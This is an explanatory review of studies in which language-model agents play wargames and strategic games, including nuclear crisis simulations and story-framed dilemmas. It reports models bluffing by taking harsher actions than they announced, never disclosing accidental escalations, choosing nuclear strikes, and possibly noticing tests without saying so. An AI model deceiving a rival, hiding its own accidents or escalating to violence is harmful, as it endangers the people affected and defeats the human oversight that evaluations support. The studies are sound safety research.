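Of the 52 wars in the basic game, 51 began in the first round. The attackers had not yet seen their rivals act, so these wars reflect what each agent assumed about a stranger, rather than broken promises or rising fear. Of the 29 games that got through the first round in peace, 28 stayed peaceful to the end.

First-round wars fell from 51 to 33 when agents could send messages, even though they could not read each other's messages until the second round. Perhaps the prospect of talking made peace seem more likely, or perhaps the longer prompt simply suggested cooperation. After the first round, messages made little difference, since 46 of the remaining 47 games stayed peaceful with them and 28 of 29 without. Some GPT-5 agents proposed a sensible rule that either side should announce an attack one round ahead, which would remove the advantage of surprise if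 anyone could enforce it.

In 25 of the 80 basic games, one copy of a model attacked while the other copy held back. An agent that held back because it expected its copy to reason the same way would have been wrong in many of these games.

### A nuclear crisis with two leaders

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) placed the models in a much more complex simulation. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, totalling 329 turns, as the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One side had more warheads and the other had a larger army.

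Each turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the rival's capital and cities. The side that chose the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a side won the game if its lead became large enough.

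Payne could measure bluffing because the announcements were separate from the actions. Claude's mild actions roughly matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time, but its stronger actions went further than announced in 60 to 70 per cent of cases. Rivals could see this record for recent turns but didn't adjust to it.

The simulation also gave each action at the nuclear level a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally turning into a more severe one, and only the side that had chosen the action knew that the escalation was unintended. Such accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. The prompt invited models to consider telling their rival about an accident, but none ever did, and rivals took the accidents for deliberate aggression. An admission might not have helped much, since a side that had escalated on purpose could also have claimed an accident. Models launched an all-out nuclear attack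 three times. Gemini chose one deliberately, and the other two happened when accidents escalated less severe actions that GPT-5.2 had chosen.

The paper reports that both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts or the forward deployment of weapons, in 95 per cent of games, and it gives the same figure for tactical nuclear use. But the second figure includes every action from a single tactical strike upwards, and two of those actions are described as threats to attack cities, with no mention of a strike. Somebody may therefore have fired a nuclear weapon in fewer than 95 per cent of games. Claude reached the level counted as tactical nuclear use in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 and GPT-5.2 in 64.

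A rate per game also sounds more alarming than a rate per decision. The average game contained about 31 decisions. If each had an independent 10 per cent chance of crossing the threshold, about 96 per cent of games of that length would cross it.

### What the deadlines changed

Nine of the games were open-ended apart from a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the side holding more territory at the deadline won. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games and won six of its eight games with a deadline. It reached the tactical nuclear level in 17 per cent of open-ended games and in all games with a deadline.

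The scoring rule can explain much of this. Suppose A holds 40 units of capacity and B holds 60, and an attack would use up 10 units and give A a 30 per cent chance of getting all 100. The expected value of attacking is 20 units, so A does better to leave B alone if it can keep its 40. But if the larger holder takes everything at the deadline, A will lose its 40 units by waiting, and attacking becomes the better choice. GPT-5.2 reasoned the same way on the last turn of a contest over minerals, where it wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", used a nuclear weapon and won.

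GPT-5.2's earlier restraint led its rivals to predict more of it. In one game, GPT-5.2 stayed cautious for 18 turns, and Gemini forecast that it would launch a conventional offensive on the 19th. GPT-5.2 instead chose a series of nuclear strikes, which an accident then turned into all-out war. Gemini's evidence about GPT-5.2 was accurate, but it came from turns when GPT-5.2 still had time to recover.

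The games with deadlines also differed from the open-ended games in what the models were told. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, one of which included the information that whoever struck first would probably survive, and another that defeat meant the destruction of the regime. There were few games, but pure luck is an unlikely explanation, because if deadlines had no effect, GPT-5.2's six losses would include all four open-ended games only about 3 per cent of the time. The difference could still come from other parts of the scenarios rather than the deadlines.

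### Why nobody gave anything up

Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender. In roughly 650 choices, no model made a concession, even when it was losing, though losing models sometimes fought less hard. The mildest action that any model chose was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which happened 45 times.

The rules of the game partly explain this result, which seems to contradict bargaining theory. In that theory, a threatened side that knows the odds prefers a concession to a fight. But in the game, one side's territorial gain was the other's loss, so the contest was zero-sum on the main measure of success and had no bargaining range. A side that chose a milder action than its rival lost ground and got nothing in return. The prompts also included a warning that the country would lose its allies or its standing if it backed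 down. A player that cared only about winning would also have had little reason to choose any of the eight concessions.

The rules didn't make nuclear war inevitable, though. When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself in an open-ended game, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, and they finished almost level. A game between two copies of Claude reached nuclear use on turn four and ended on turn seven.

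### The same dilemmas as stories

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, the agents knew they were playing a game. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) disguised the game as a story. They took risks from a public catalogue of AI dangers and had a language model turn them into 1,535 short scenarios, each with the payoffs of one of six standard games. In one Prisoner's Dilemma, a defence minister must either accept limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival makes the same choice. Fifteen models each played both sides, and the researchers counted how often the result had the highest combined payoff.

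The average score was 61 per cent, with 77 per cent in Chicken, 57 per cent in the Stag Hunt and 47 per cent in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Models were more peaceful in the Prisoner's Dilemma than theory predicts for a single round. The Stag Hunt score is more worrying, because many models chose the safe option even though both sides do best by holding back together. Scores also varied widely between models. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 98 per cent and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 2 per cent.

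The models' choices depended partly on the story. When Cobben and colleagues removed it and showed only the payoffs, models chose the equilibrium action in 91 per cent of Prisoner's Dilemmas. Adding the numbers to the story lowered the cooperative score in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken by about 11 points. In game theory, rewording a game should not affect choices if the payoffs stay the same. But a model that reads about a war may give weight to the people who would die in it, and the numbers in the table would then not be its actual payoffs.

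The researchers also described various remedies to the models. A trusted mediator who advises both sides raised the average score by 31 points. Messages and binding contracts helped overall, but in Chicken they increased collisions from 6 per cent of games to 26 per cent with messages and 38 per cent with contracts. Models that learned the other driver would swerve often drove straight on, which is the best reply but leads to a crash when both sides receive the same reassurance.

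### Where does the escalation come from?

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, defence analysts League and Dawson (2026) describe a wargame in which AI players led two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with an old border dispute. The analysts expected escalation, but the players avoided war, though they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. They avoided war again after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the designers then instructed Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

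League and Dawson suggest that escalation comes from the objectives in a game, not from the models' dispositions. They were partly answering Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who blame the training data, which they think contains many arguments for escalation and few for backing down. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't decide between the explanations. Their players also wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a menu, so either the objectives or the way players chose moves could account for the calmer games. Running one crisis in four versions, with and without an assigned goal and with and without a menu, would separate the two effects.

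Given the same prompt, GPT-5 went to war in 95 per cent of its basic games and Sonnet in none, so the objective in the prompt can't be the only cause of their behaviour. Developers probably train on much of the same public text, so that text is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Later stages of training may matter more. Payne suspects that training on human ratings made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate until it faced certain defeat, but admits that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this.

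Models don't seem to behave consistently across games either. Sonnet was the most peaceful model in the simple attack game and GPT-5 the most warlike. In the open-ended nuclear crises, Claude Sonnet 4 won every game against another model by escalating, while GPT-5.2 held back and lost. The comparison is imperfect because the versions differ, but the results are a reason not to label any one company's models as peaceful.

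Role-play makes these results harder to interpret. The prompt in the nuclear crisis described one of the leaders as unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures, so Gemini was staying in character when it played that leader and called its reputation for unpredictability a tool. Payne replies that the models kept their distinctive styles whichever leader they played. That is good evidence that the models differ from each other, but it doesn't show what any of them would do without a character to play, or in a setting that didn't evoke Cold War strategy texts.

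The explanation based on objectives is less reassuring about a conflict between two AI systems with opposing orders, because each system would be in Red's position from the start.

### From the simulation to a real conflict

A model that orders a nuclear strike in a simulation harms nobody, and it may well recognise that it is in a simulation. Cobben and colleagues had another model search the players' written reasoning for signs that they had noticed a test and changed their behaviour to pass it. Such signs appeared in well under 1 per cent of cases. This method can't detect a model that notices the test but doesn't mention it in its written reasoning.

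The menus also gave the simulated presidents no way to stop and ask a human to settle the conflict, as several agents on Anthropic's server did. None of these experiments let the players inspect each other's code or sign a binding treaty, apart from the contracts that *GT-HARMBENCH* described in its prompts, so they can't test the solutions that would be available only to software. The nuclear crises had no human players for comparison. In an earlier wargame between the United States and China, according to Jensen and colleagues, models could be more aggressive than national security experts, and the models' choices shifted with the scenario.

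Developers have also released successors to GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, and the percentages may not apply to them. The effects of changing the rules are more likely than the percentages to hold for newer models, particularly where theory also predicts those effects. Before putting an agent into a contest, an owner could check whether the last round is known in advance, whether the leader takes the whole prize, and whether the rival's first move is unknown.

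A few tests would not be enough to establish whether an agent will attack in a crisis. Jensen and colleagues put 151 expert-written scenarios about nuclear policy to eight models, five times each, with different countries in the deciding role. In the scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate for three models. All five answers to the same question agreed only 43 per cent of the time, although only the order of the options changed between runs. If an agent attacks in one out of five identical crises, there is a four-in-five chance that it will not attack in a single test, and about a one-in-nine chance that it will not attack in any of ten tests.
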